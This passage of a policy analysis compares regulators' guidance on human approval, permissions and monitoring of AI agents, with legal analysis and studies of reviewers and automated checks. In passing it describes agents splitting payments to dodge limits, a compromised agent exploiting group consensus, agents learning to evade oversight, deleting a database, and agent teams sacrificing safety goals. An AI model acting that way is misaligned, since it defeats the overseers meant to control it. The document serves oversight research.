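All four bodies accept that software may have to monitor agents, but they disagree about whether agents can also approve actions in place of a person. The six agencies would let several agents approve an action with moderate stakes. They also suggest having a second agent check each new task against the organisation's policy before the first agent starts it.

IMDA lets agents monitor and test other agents, but its approval checkpoints require a human. In IMDA's case studies, the compliance-software company Cyber Sierra uses a language model to judge an agent's draft answers to security questionnaires. The system also checks each draft using numerical scores, and stops if the draft has not passed both checks within three attempts. These checks assess the quality of a document, and relying on a similar model to release a payment would be a much bigger step.

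The data-protection authorities also keep a person in charge. The AEPD uses monitoring agents to alert people. The ICO imagines "DPO agents" that would help a data protection officer, who monitors an organisation's compliance with data-protection law. The agents might search for new or risky uses of data, and the officer would decide what they could do and which systems they could access.

Part of the explanation is legal. Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement depend on whether a human took part in a decision. A decision about a customer is still solely automated if three agents approve it, so the legal safeguards apply if it affects the customer significantly. Security engineers, however, are used to dividing a task among several components so that no single failure is enough to cause harm.

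That method works best when the components fail independently, but the agencies warn that one compromised agent can exploit the "trust and consensus mechanisms" of a group. An attack on one agent could therefore also undermine the approval meant to stop it, which is a good reason to keep a person involved whenever the shop could not easily absorb the loss.

### Who sets the threshold for approval

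None of the four bodies says how large a payment has to be before a person must approve it. The six agencies leave decisions about approval to system designers or operators and say the agent should not make them. AEPD assigns these decisions to the controller, which must document its reasons and base them on evidence. IMDA leaves them to the organisation. IMDA and AEPD add that users may set their own limits.

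Whether users should have that choice depends on whose money is at risk. Someone whose AI assistant buys her groceries pays for its mistakes, so it makes sense to let her require approval for anything above £20. A shop's refund agent spends the shop's money, so the shop would be unwise to let a customer seeking a refund set the approval limit. IMDA describes users' limits as going "beyond organisation-defined limits", which suggests that users can add restrictions but not remove the organisation's.

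The agencies do not mention users when they say who should decide. This may be because they are concerned with security, and in their patching scenario the person who instructs the agent is the attacker.

IMDA and AEPD suggest checkpoints for unusual behaviour, which are harder to reconcile with the agencies' rule. If an agent monitors for this behaviour, an AI system is deciding when to involve a person. That fits the rule only if the agent can add checkpoints but not remove them.

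### How much responsibility a user can carry

IMDA makes user responsibility one of its four dimensions and says human accountability extends to the people who use agents. It suggests, for example, that organisations ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides. The ICO doubts that end users can carry sole responsibility for governing agents, and AEPD says neither a user nor a supervisor can replace the controller's diligence. The six agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but they don't say how much of it a user should bear.

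The difference is smaller than it looks, because IMDA also holds organisations accountable for their agents. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides the work sensibly. Its agents draft sections of internal reports, and the specialists who use them must review each draft before relying on it. Another person is responsible for whether the tool suits its purpose, and the development team manages changes to the underlying model, so users do not have to detect a faulty update alone.

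This works because PwC's users can check a draft for accuracy, which a customer of the shop usually cannot do. If the refund agent tells her that the return period has expired, she cannot see the shop's records, so asking her to double-check the answer gives her a duty she cannot fulfil. The ICO and AEPD are right to be stricter here, and the law supports them because it places data-protection duties mainly on the controller.

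### What an agent's written reasoning is worth

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. IMDA warns that this text is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what an agent did. The six agencies advise organisations to monitor agents' internal reasoning and to flag any difference between an agent's stated intentions and its actions.

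These positions are compatible. IMDA also suggests logging an agent's reasoning so that users can check it, and the agencies warn that agents may give false information. IMDA's warning appears in a passage on training reviewers, who might approve an action because the explanation sounds convincing. The agencies advise people who look for signs of trouble and can compare the reasoning with other records.

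An agent's reasoning can therefore justify suspicion while giving little reason for trust. Someone should stop the refund agent if it writes that it will split a payment to stay below the limit. But when it writes that the customer's photograph shows a cracked kettle, the reviewer should still look at the photograph.

AEPD is more sceptical than IMDA about whether language models reason. It says that a model draws on ways of dividing up tasks that were in its training data, and does not "reason" at all. AEPD still wants organisations to record the chain of thought, but it uses the term more broadly, for the agent's whole sequence of steps, including the tools it calls and the data it retrieves.

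AEPD also advises limiting how much an agent reveals about its reasoning, because an outsider could infer confidential information from the explanations. The shop might keep the full text of the reasoning for its own investigators and give customers reasons based on their order records.

The ICO notes that some current agents have a window in which they describe what they are doing. It does not discuss whether those descriptions are faithful, but says that any record an agent makes of its decisions would need to be verifiable and accurate.

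### Two refunds and a closed account

Suppose the shop sells in the UK, Spain and Singapore and wants to follow all four texts. Its refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can make payments. The agent refunds £40 for a broken kettle. It then proposes refunding £4,000 to a café owner whose coffee machine arrived damaged, and later closing the account of a customer whose repeated claims look fraudulent.

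#### The agent pays £40

IMDA leaves the threshold to the shop, which can let the £40 go through and audit it later.

The ICO is more concerned with the data than with the payment. Its example of a person who lets an agent make purchases up to a certain sum suggests that it would not object to a small automatic refund, though it does not say what counts as small. The agent must use only the personal data it needs, so it should not search the customer's other orders without a reason.

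AEPD would also let the shop decide if it documents its reasons. The refund is too minor for Article 22, but the agent has all three features in AEPD's rule of 2, so it needs human supervision or another safeguard even for a £40 refund. AEPD does not say how strong that other safeguard must be.

The six agencies give the least certain answer. Their restriction to low-risk tasks might rule out the agent, but if the shop treats it as a starting point, it could reasonably begin with small refunds. The agencies' rule on approval mentions only moderate and high stakes, which implies that the agent could make a low-stakes payment without approval.

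A limit on each payment does not limit the total. A hundred refunds of £40 cost as much as one of £4,000, and a fraudster who discovers the limit can stay below it. IMDA suggests restricting how often an agent can use a tool, and the agencies also recommend rate limits. The shop could also cap total refunds per day, much as Terminal 3 caps each payroll run.

#### The agent proposes to pay £4,000

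If the shop's threshold is below £4,000, IMDA would have an employee approve the payment, and the system would refuse it if nobody was available. AEPD would probably want approval too, since it also lists payments as irreversible. AEPD also says the employee needs the authority to refuse, enough time, and information such as the delivery record and photographs of the machine. Neither agency says whether a large retailer could set its threshold at £5,000, in which case no employee would see the request.

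The ICO's example implies that the agent would ask for permission above the chosen sum, but it describes what current agents can do and does not tell shops to set such a limit. UK law would matter more if the agent refused the refund, because losing £4,000 could significantly affect a café owner who trades alone. If it did, she would be entitled to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The ICO does not say how large a refund must be to count as significant.

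Under the six agencies' guidance, a person must approve the payment only if the shop classifies it as high stakes. A small shop probably would, while a supermarket chain probably would not. The agencies offer no test for deciding which payments are high stakes.

#### The agent proposes to close an account

The best answer here is to limit the agent's access. A refund agent does not need a tool for closing accounts, so under least privilege it would not have one and could only suggest the closure to an employee. The case is harder when a shop has already given the agent that tool.

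If the shop has no approval policy for this action, IMDA says the system should refuse it. If the shop does have one, closure would probably need approval, because it may create legal liability or permanently delete data. IMDA does not say whether a temporary suspension, which an employee could easily lift, also needs approval.

The six agencies would want a new permission check for the request and a person to approve a high-impact closure, but they do not discuss telling the customer or letting him object.

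The data-protection authorities focus on those questions. If the agent closes the account on its own and this significantly affects the customer, the AEPD would apply Article 22. Even if Article 22 does not apply, the AEPD expects the shop to manage the risk and consider whether it can reverse the action, particularly if closing the account deletes the customer's data. The ICO notes that UK law requires similar safeguards for significant automated decisions.

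Neither authority says whether losing a shopping account is serious enough. It would be a nuisance for most customers, but the case for treating it as serious would be stronger for someone with £600 in store credit. Whoever reviews the proposal should also find out why the agent suspected fraud, since three claims for broken kettles may just mean the shop sold a faulty batch.

### Differences of substance and differences of remit

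Some of these gaps exist because the bodies have different jobs. The six agencies leave out a customer's right to contest a decision, which is unsurprising because they advise on security. The shop can combine the texts by having an employee approve the closure, as the agencies advise, and giving the customer an explanation and a way to object.

The bodies disagree in substance on two questions. The first is whether several agents can approve a moderately serious action without a person. The second is whether an organisation may give an agent high-risk work once strong limits are in place. Both answers depend on how often the checking agents and the limits fail, and none of the four bodies gives figures for that.

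Differences in remit can also create conflicts, as with logs. The agencies want comprehensive records of prompts, memory, reasoning and actions. IMDA wants records of an agent's failures to be impossible to delete. AEPD wants strict retention periods and systems that let people exercise their right to erasure. If the customer with the closed account asks the shop to delete his data, the shop may not be able to satisfy all three.

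The shop could follow the AEPD's advice on separate logs and set a deletion date that leaves enough time to resolve disputes. Its security team would then lose some evidence it might need to trace an old attack. But where the GDPR requires the shop to erase the data, the shop cannot refuse solely because of voluntary advice to keep it.

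## How far the guidance departs from rules for decision-support tools

Rules for decision-support tools assume that software produces an output and a person weighs it before deciding. Ranking software, for example, gives a recruiter a list of applicants, but she reads their applications and chooses whom to interview, so the list affects nobody until she acts on it.

Suppose a recruiter's employer replaces her decision-support software with an agent. It reads 200 applications, looks up former employers online, scores everyone, books interviews with ten people and emails rejections to the other 190. The work takes 300 steps, and most applicants may have their answer before the recruiter sees any scores. The guidance on agents departs from the rules for decision-support tools in five ways, though not every authority makes all five changes.

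### From one decision to a sequence of actions

A recruiter oversees ranking software at one point, when reading the list. With an agent, someone has to choose which of the 300 steps need a person and what the agent may do between them. IMDA, AEPD and the six cyber security agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate all ask organisations to make that choice. The cyber security agencies also want operators to compare an agent's current objective with the approved one before it acts. This could catch a recruitment agent that has moved on from shortlisting applicants to negotiating their salaries.

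AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that errors build up over a long task. Checking only the end result therefore becomes less reliable. If a task had 300 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, about one run in four would contain a mistake.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* makes this shift too, and extends monitoring to the full system, including third-party agents and tools. The ICO mostly restates the older rule, because the duties it lists still concern decisions about people and their right to contest them.

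Canada had a partial version of this rule before any of these texts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is mandatory for federal institutions and covers systems that assist or replace a human decision-maker's judgement, which may include agents. For decisions at impact levels III and IV, the two highest, the directive requires human intervention at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. The directive therefore covers steps within the process, but it is still written for processes that end in one decision.

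### From reviewing outputs to setting permissions

The recruiter could judge the old software by reading its list. Reading the agent's rejection emails after it sends them is much less useful, so the employer has to decide beforehand whether the agent may send them.

IMDA, AEPD, the Digital Transformation Agency and the six agencies all make this shift. FINRA goes furthest, suggesting that brokerages keep agents out of trading and payment systems. The six agencies also recommend changing permissions while the agent works, by issuing credentials for a high-impact action only when the agent needs them and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

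The ICO reaches a similar result through the existing duty of data minimisation, which limits which databases an organisation may connect to an agent. The duty does not cover actions that need no extra data, such as sending a rejection.

None of the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what a system can access. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, look for limits on access in Article 15, which covers cybersecurity. They argue that any technical standard implementing Article 15 for systems with tools would have to deal with privileges. The EU may therefore end up with binding rules on permissions, but as a security requirement and only for high-risk systems.

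### From seriousness to reversibility

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously a decision affects someone. In the guidance on agents, it also matters whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA and the six agencies make reversibility part of the risk assessment, and the Digital Transformation Agency wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. AEPD asks controllers to consider both how seriously an action affects a person and whether it can be reversed. Singapore's 2020 framework mentioned reversibility only in a footnote, so the change is mainly in emphasis. The ICO still considers only the significance of the decision.

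The two tests can lead to different results. If the agent marks an applicant as unqualified in the employer's database, anyone can change the entry back, but the mistake is serious if it keeps her from getting the job. If the agent emails her the wrong interview time, nobody can unsend the email, but a second one solves the problem. An employer that sorted actions by reversibility alone would have a person handle the email and leave the database entry to the agent.

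### From competent reviewers to attentive ones

Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 adds that these people must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Neither rule expressly requires anyone to check later whether they still read what they approve.

Only IMDA and AEPD clearly shift towards checking the human reviewers. IMDA does this through override rates and response times, and AEPD through audits of human supervision. The six agencies want organisations to test the agent but do not ask them to test its reviewers. NIST warns about consent fatigue but does not recommend a way to measure it.

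UK data-protection law already requires human involvement to be meaningful, and the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions says it must be active rather than tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. This sets a standard for human review but leaves open how an employer would notice that the review was getting worse.

The ICO's findings on recruitment tools, which Inside Privacy also reports, suggest that employers need to audit reviewers even when they don't use agents. Such audits therefore correct the older approach to decision-support tools as well as adding a check for agents.

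### From human review to automated monitoring

Nearly all the authorities accept that people need software to help them watch an agent. IMDA recommends controls that work during the task because, it says, safeguards fixed at the design stage may miss risks that appear only when an agent deals with users and other systems. AEPD and the six agencies also recommend automated alerts, while the ICO only predicts that organisations may need supervisor agents.

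Keeping more records is not enough. The six agencies warn that agents produce very large logs, often repetitive or loosely structured, which make important entries harder to find. They suggest combining human review with automated analysis. In the recruitment case, software could find in the log every applicant the agent rejected after a failed web search, and the recruiter could read those few cases carefully.

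This departs less from Article 14 than it may seem. Under the article, people must be able to monitor a system and developers should provide suitable interface tools, so no one is expected to do the monitoring unaided.

### Two views of the existing law

Legal writers disagree about whether Articles 14 and 22 can apply to agents without amendment. Some say both are already general enough. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act never defines "agent" because legislators chose to regulate AI systems by what they do. The Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent meets every part of that definition.

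Article 14 supports this view. It requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, and a stop button would make little sense for software that only produced lists. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a person who approves or rejects an agent's proposed action, with a record of the choice, is exercising the oversight the Act calls for. Article 22 of the GDPR has always been about decisions that software makes alone. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* likewise interprets the AEPD's guidance to mean that whether the article applies depends on a decision's effects and on how meaningfully people intervene, whatever the technology.

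The EU wrote its AI Act before agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 of the Act "naively" assumes that people can make sense of a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse what it does. The paper also argues that the Act treats AI systems as having stable risks and clear boundaries, which an agent that adapts and works through other systems may not have.

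These positions conflict less than they first appear to, because a law can apply to a product that cannot comply with it. Nannini and colleagues think the Act covers agents, but also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. Once the high-risk rules apply, nobody could lawfully put such an agent on the EU market.

Neither side disputes that Article 14 covers agents only if they are high-risk. But how an agent is used can change its category. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, a customer-service agent that pays refunds becomes high-risk if it is used in decisions about credit or insurance.

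### Article 14's five abilities over 300 steps

The disagreement is easier to judge by asking what the recruiter could actually do while overseeing the agent.

She can partly **understand and monitor** the agent. Training can teach her that it handles career breaks poorly. But at thirty seconds a step, following one run would take her two and a half hours, and the same instructions may lead to different actions next time. With alerts and a summary of unusual steps, she could still detect many anomalies. Whether this is enough depends on how "appropriate and proportionate" applies to agents, which the Act does not specify.

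The recruiter can be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Article 14 particularly mentions systems that give people recommendations, where the danger is that she agrees too readily. An agent that acts by itself may never show her a recommendation to question, in which case trusting it too much means not checking what it does at all.

**Correct interpretation** of a score is realistic, but a chain of actions is difficult to interpret. To interpret a rejection, the recruiter needs to know which earlier findings led to it. The company that built the agent may be unable to tell her, because it often relies on another company's language model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough detail for this kind of oversight.

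Her power to **refuse, override or reverse** depends almost entirely on timing. If the agent must wait before sending rejections, she has full power at the step that matters most. Once the emails have gone, she can apologise and invite an applicant back, but they may have accepted another job. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a rollback must return to a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

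The ability to interrupt an agent is easy to provide but hard to use in time. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a kill switch works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. That is true of an automatic switch, but a person with a stop button can react to something unexpected if they see it soon enough. Nannini and colleagues warn that training through rewards could teach an agent to evade oversight.

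The recruiter could therefore have most of these abilities if someone divided the agent's work into a few stages, limited what it could do in each and made it pause before the rejections. She could not have them if the agent planned and completed all 300 steps without a pause. Sending her every step would not help either, because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes, it would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. The article fits agents well enough when their designers have already made the first two shifts, but it does not require those shifts.

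The employer's duties may be a bigger weakness than the wording of the five abilities. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act requires the agent's developer to design and specify oversight measures but does not clearly require the employer to implement them. The employer must follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise. A developer could narrow the gap by writing the checkpoint into the instructions, or close it by building an agent that cannot send rejections without approval.

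Technical standards may eventually settle some of this. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and in 2025 they aimed to finish the most delayed drafts by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues cite a prediction by The Future Society, a non-profit, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

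### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 raises a different difficulty. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it is based on automated processing of data, it is based solely on that processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The decision is fairly easy to find with ranking software but harder to find with the recruitment agent, which decides what to search for, concludes that an applicant lacks a licence, gives her a low score, applies a cut-off and sends the rejection.

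A ruling by the EU's highest court makes it less safe for the employer to rely on a recruiter's review to avoid Article 22. Having the recruiter genuinely consider each rejection before approving it could work if the rejection is the decision that Article 22 covers. That is the obvious reading, because the applicant loses the job at that point. The ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated scores lenders used when deciding on loans.

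According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the court asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide. The paper concludes that an organisation can satisfy the AI Act's rules on automation bias and competent oversight and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, if a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60, the automated score may count as the decision even though she approves each rejection.

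SCHUFA involved one score and one loan, so applying it to an agent requires working out which of the agent's steps counts as the decision. A sensible method would be to start from the significant effect and work backwards to the automated finding that determined it. If the agent wrongly concluded that the applicant had no licence, and the low score and rejection followed automatically, the finding about the licence decided her case. If ten small judgements each lowered her score a little, no single judgement decided it, and it makes more sense to treat the whole sequence as the decision. AEPD has not adopted either approach, and the courts have little earlier experience to draw on because they hardly ever applied the rule that preceded Article 22.

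The UK may end up with a broad reading of "decision". Under the ICO's *What is ADM*, a system's decision about a person counts as automated decision-making if it is significant and lacks meaningful human involvement. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the ICO's draft guidance proposes an "expansive meaning" for "decision", which starts from "a conclusion or outcome". The agent's finding about the licence is a conclusion, so it could count as automated decision-making if it were also significant and lacked meaningful human involvement.

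A decision may still count as automated even if a person was involved at some stage. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* notes that many decisions people regard as automated have some human involvement. A recruiter, for example, may have written the job description and chosen the cut-off, but neither task involves considering the applicant the agent rejected.

The classification also affects what the applicant can find out. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the UK right to meaningful information about a system's logic now applies only to decisions covered by the safeguards in Article 22C. If the employer treats the finding about the licence as only preparation for the recruiter's decision, the applicant may have no right to learn how the agent reached that finding. Slaughter and May describe a cautious approach in the ICO's draft, under which an organisation that cannot confidently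 identify which cases need the safeguards should apply them to all cases. That is probably the easiest course to defend for an agent whose steps vary from run to run.

### What voluntary guidance can do in law

Following voluntary guidance can be evidence that a company has obeyed the law, but it is not proof. Many legal duties require "reasonable" care or "appropriate" measures, and a court or regulator needs a standard against which to judge the company's conduct. In a negligence claim, for example, a customer could point out that six national agencies had advised requiring approval before an agent deletes critical records. A company that had followed the advice could cite it in its defence. Courts in common-law countries such as the UK and Singapore may consider such guidance but are not bound by it, and they may give less weight to texts this new, particularly where the texts disagree.

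A company that complies with an official harmonised standard under the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Under the GDPR, following an approved code of conduct can help a controller demonstrate compliance. IMDA's framework and the six agencies' guidance are neither harmonised standards nor approved codes, so a company can use them to explain its choices but gains no presumption of compliance.

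Even exploratory texts can become standards in practice. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) advises companies to consider documenting their compliance with the UK GDPR and benchmarking it against the ICO's report, although the ICO says the report is not guidance. Such records can also be used against a company. If the employer follows IMDA's advice and finds that its recruiter approves every rejection within two seconds, but does nothing about it, an applicant's lawyer could use those figures to show that the review was not meaningful.

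A company can also follow the guidance faithfully and still break the law.

| What the organisation does | Rule it may still breach | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Has a person approve only the final rejection, as IMDA's lighter levels of oversight allow | Article 22 of the GDPR | The agent's score may have been the real decision |
| Accepts the risk that remains after limiting a recruitment agent, as IMDA allows | The AI Act, from December 2027 | Ranking job applicants is high-risk whatever the employer's own assessment |
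| Lets several agents approve an action it considers moderate-stakes, as the six agencies suggest | Canada's directive, if the organisation is a federal institution | A human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels |
| Satisfies AEPD's rule of 2 | Data minimisation under the GDPR | A secure agent may still use more personal data than it needs |
| Records how quickly each reviewer responds, as IMDA suggests | The GDPR | Response times are employees' personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis and must inform them |

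Canada's case is the most awkward because its cyber security centre helped write the joint guidance. The joint guidance is compatible with Canada's own rules only if a federal institution treats every decision at the two highest impact levels as high-stakes, but the guidance contains no such instruction.

An organisation can avoid most of these conflicts by identifying its binding duties before choosing voluntary measures. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the recruitment agent, the inventory would include "sends rejections to applicants". That entry is reason enough for the employer to check Article 22 and the AI Act's high-risk rules before deciding how many approvals the recruiter can handle.

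## Evidence on whether the recommended measures work

The official texts give almost no figures on how well their measures work. Researchers and companies have published some since early 2026, mostly about coding agents. A programmer who approves a command and a shop employee who approves a refund are in slightly different positions, but both have to judge an action that an agent planned, often while busy with other work.

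### How closely people look before they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking.

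Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people read approval requests. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. IMDA and NIST warn about this decline.

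Testers have less to lose than people working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check.

People did better in a shorter experiment. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

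These participants had several advantages. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, they finished in minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave them frequent reason to stay alert. Some may also have allowed out-of-bounds actions because they welcomed the extra help. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate to about 68%.

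Mistakes inside finished work are harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted mistake that passed the checks the programmers could run. The programmers resolved 28% of these mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. When they missed a mistake, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five in 79% of the failed tasks with a valid rating.

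The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Many developers still rely on such checks in their work, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

### What changes with experience

People who use agents more tend to approve fewer individual actions. Blockchain News reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Part of the shift may come from people changing a default setting they never liked, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

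Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That can work when an agent writing code goes wrong slowly, but it would not have saved the database that an agent deleted in nine seconds.

Practice with agents doesn't seem to make people better at finding mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agent tools and success on the planted errors. Skill in the programming language did matter, with beginners resolving 17% of the errors and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. This supports the demand by IMDA and AEPD that reviewers understand the work itself, and suggests that training in how to use the agent is no substitute for that understanding.

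The information in an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The reports all describe failures, so they can't show how often approval succeeds, but they support IMDA's advice to state the risk plainly.

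### How much time approval takes

If an organisation's agents take 5,000 actions a day and send 10% of them to a person, reviewing those 500 requests at 30 seconds each would take about 4.2 hours. One employee could manage that, but most of the requests would arrive after the point at which Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in twenty.

The thirty-second figure may also be too high or too low. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, and at that pace the 500 requests would take little more than an hour. If a reviewer needed five minutes to open the order, look at the photographs and check the customer's history, the same requests would take almost 42 hours. One person could complete 96 such reviews in an eight-hour day, or about 2% of the agents' actions.

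The arithmetic favours the common advice to save approval for a few serious actions.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

If reviewers reject only real errors, the override rate that IMDA recommends tracking equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. An agent that makes few errors, most of which are caught, can therefore have the same override rate as an agent that makes many errors, most of which are missed.

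| Per 10,000 proposed actions | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 1% | 8% |
| Errors the agent makes | 100 | 800 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 80 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 720 |

The second arrangement lets through 36 times as many errors as the first, but a manager who saw only the override rate would think the two were equally safe.

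Planting known errors would show whether a reviewer is careful or careless. The online shop could mix 50 false refund proposals into an employee's normal work over several weeks and make sure approving one pays out nothing. The careful reviewer would catch about 40 of them and the careless one about five. The shop could then divide the override rate for real proposals by the catch rate to estimate how often the agent is wrong. For the careful reviewer, 0.8% divided by 80% gives 1%, and for the careless one, 0.8% divided by 10% gives 8%.

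The estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers don't reject good proposals for other reasons. The second assumption often fails. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests, and dividing that by the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would imply that 22% of the agent's requests were dangerous, which is implausible. The users and testers are different people, but users probably also reject requests when they change their minds or prefer another approach. If reviewers recorded a reason for each rejection, the shop could exclude those cases.

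Planted errors could also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that a reviewer who has just learned of a planted error may be more alert for a short time, so the shop should space the tests irregularly.

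The same experiment gives some support to IMDA's second measure, response time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so a long response doesn't prove careful checking. But a two-second approval of a complicated refund is still a good reason to look into a reviewer's work.

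### Deciding in advance

People seem to examine a plan more critically than a single step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This gives some support to NIST's "flight plans" and IMDA's suggestion that reviewers edit a plan before the agent starts. It doesn't show that users catch more dangers when reviewing plans, since they may reject a plan because it builds the wrong feature.

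Rules that users set for themselves did badly in Yan's experiment. A separate group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who were asked to approve each action.

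Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that were later referred to them. They had fewer requests to answer, but setting the rules also took time, and the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable. Participants in all the groups reported a high sense of control.

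Yan added people to this group after the main recruitment, so assignment wasn't fully random. The result still weakens the case for relying on user-set limits, which IMDA and AEPD both allow. It is less relevant to limits that an organisation sets, because a shop that blocks refunds above £50 in the payment tool has made a decision, unlike a customer who chooses "ask".

### Agents that check other agents

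The six cyber agencies would let several agents approve an action with moderate stakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of that idea. It compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In the main experiments, a team had one manager and eight coders. The researchers used five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

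One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both was impossible with the data supplied, so the software showed which goal the agents had favoured.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's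 results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by other agents didn't reliably help. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager share a written safety specification with all the agents.

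The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tested the finished system less often than single agents did, and when they found harm they were less likely to fix it, because it lay outside their own part of the work. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task.

The agents in this study were all Claude models, and they reviewed software rather than approving payments. Even so, the study weakens the assumption that agreement among more agents means more safety. A shop that wants agents to check refunds would do better to make one agent responsible for the whole transaction than to have several agents vote.

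A separate automated check with one narrow task performed much better than human approval. Anthropic ran the check on the same dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 89% of the commands. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total stopped to 943 of 1,053, a gain of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the automated check with artificial attacks, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

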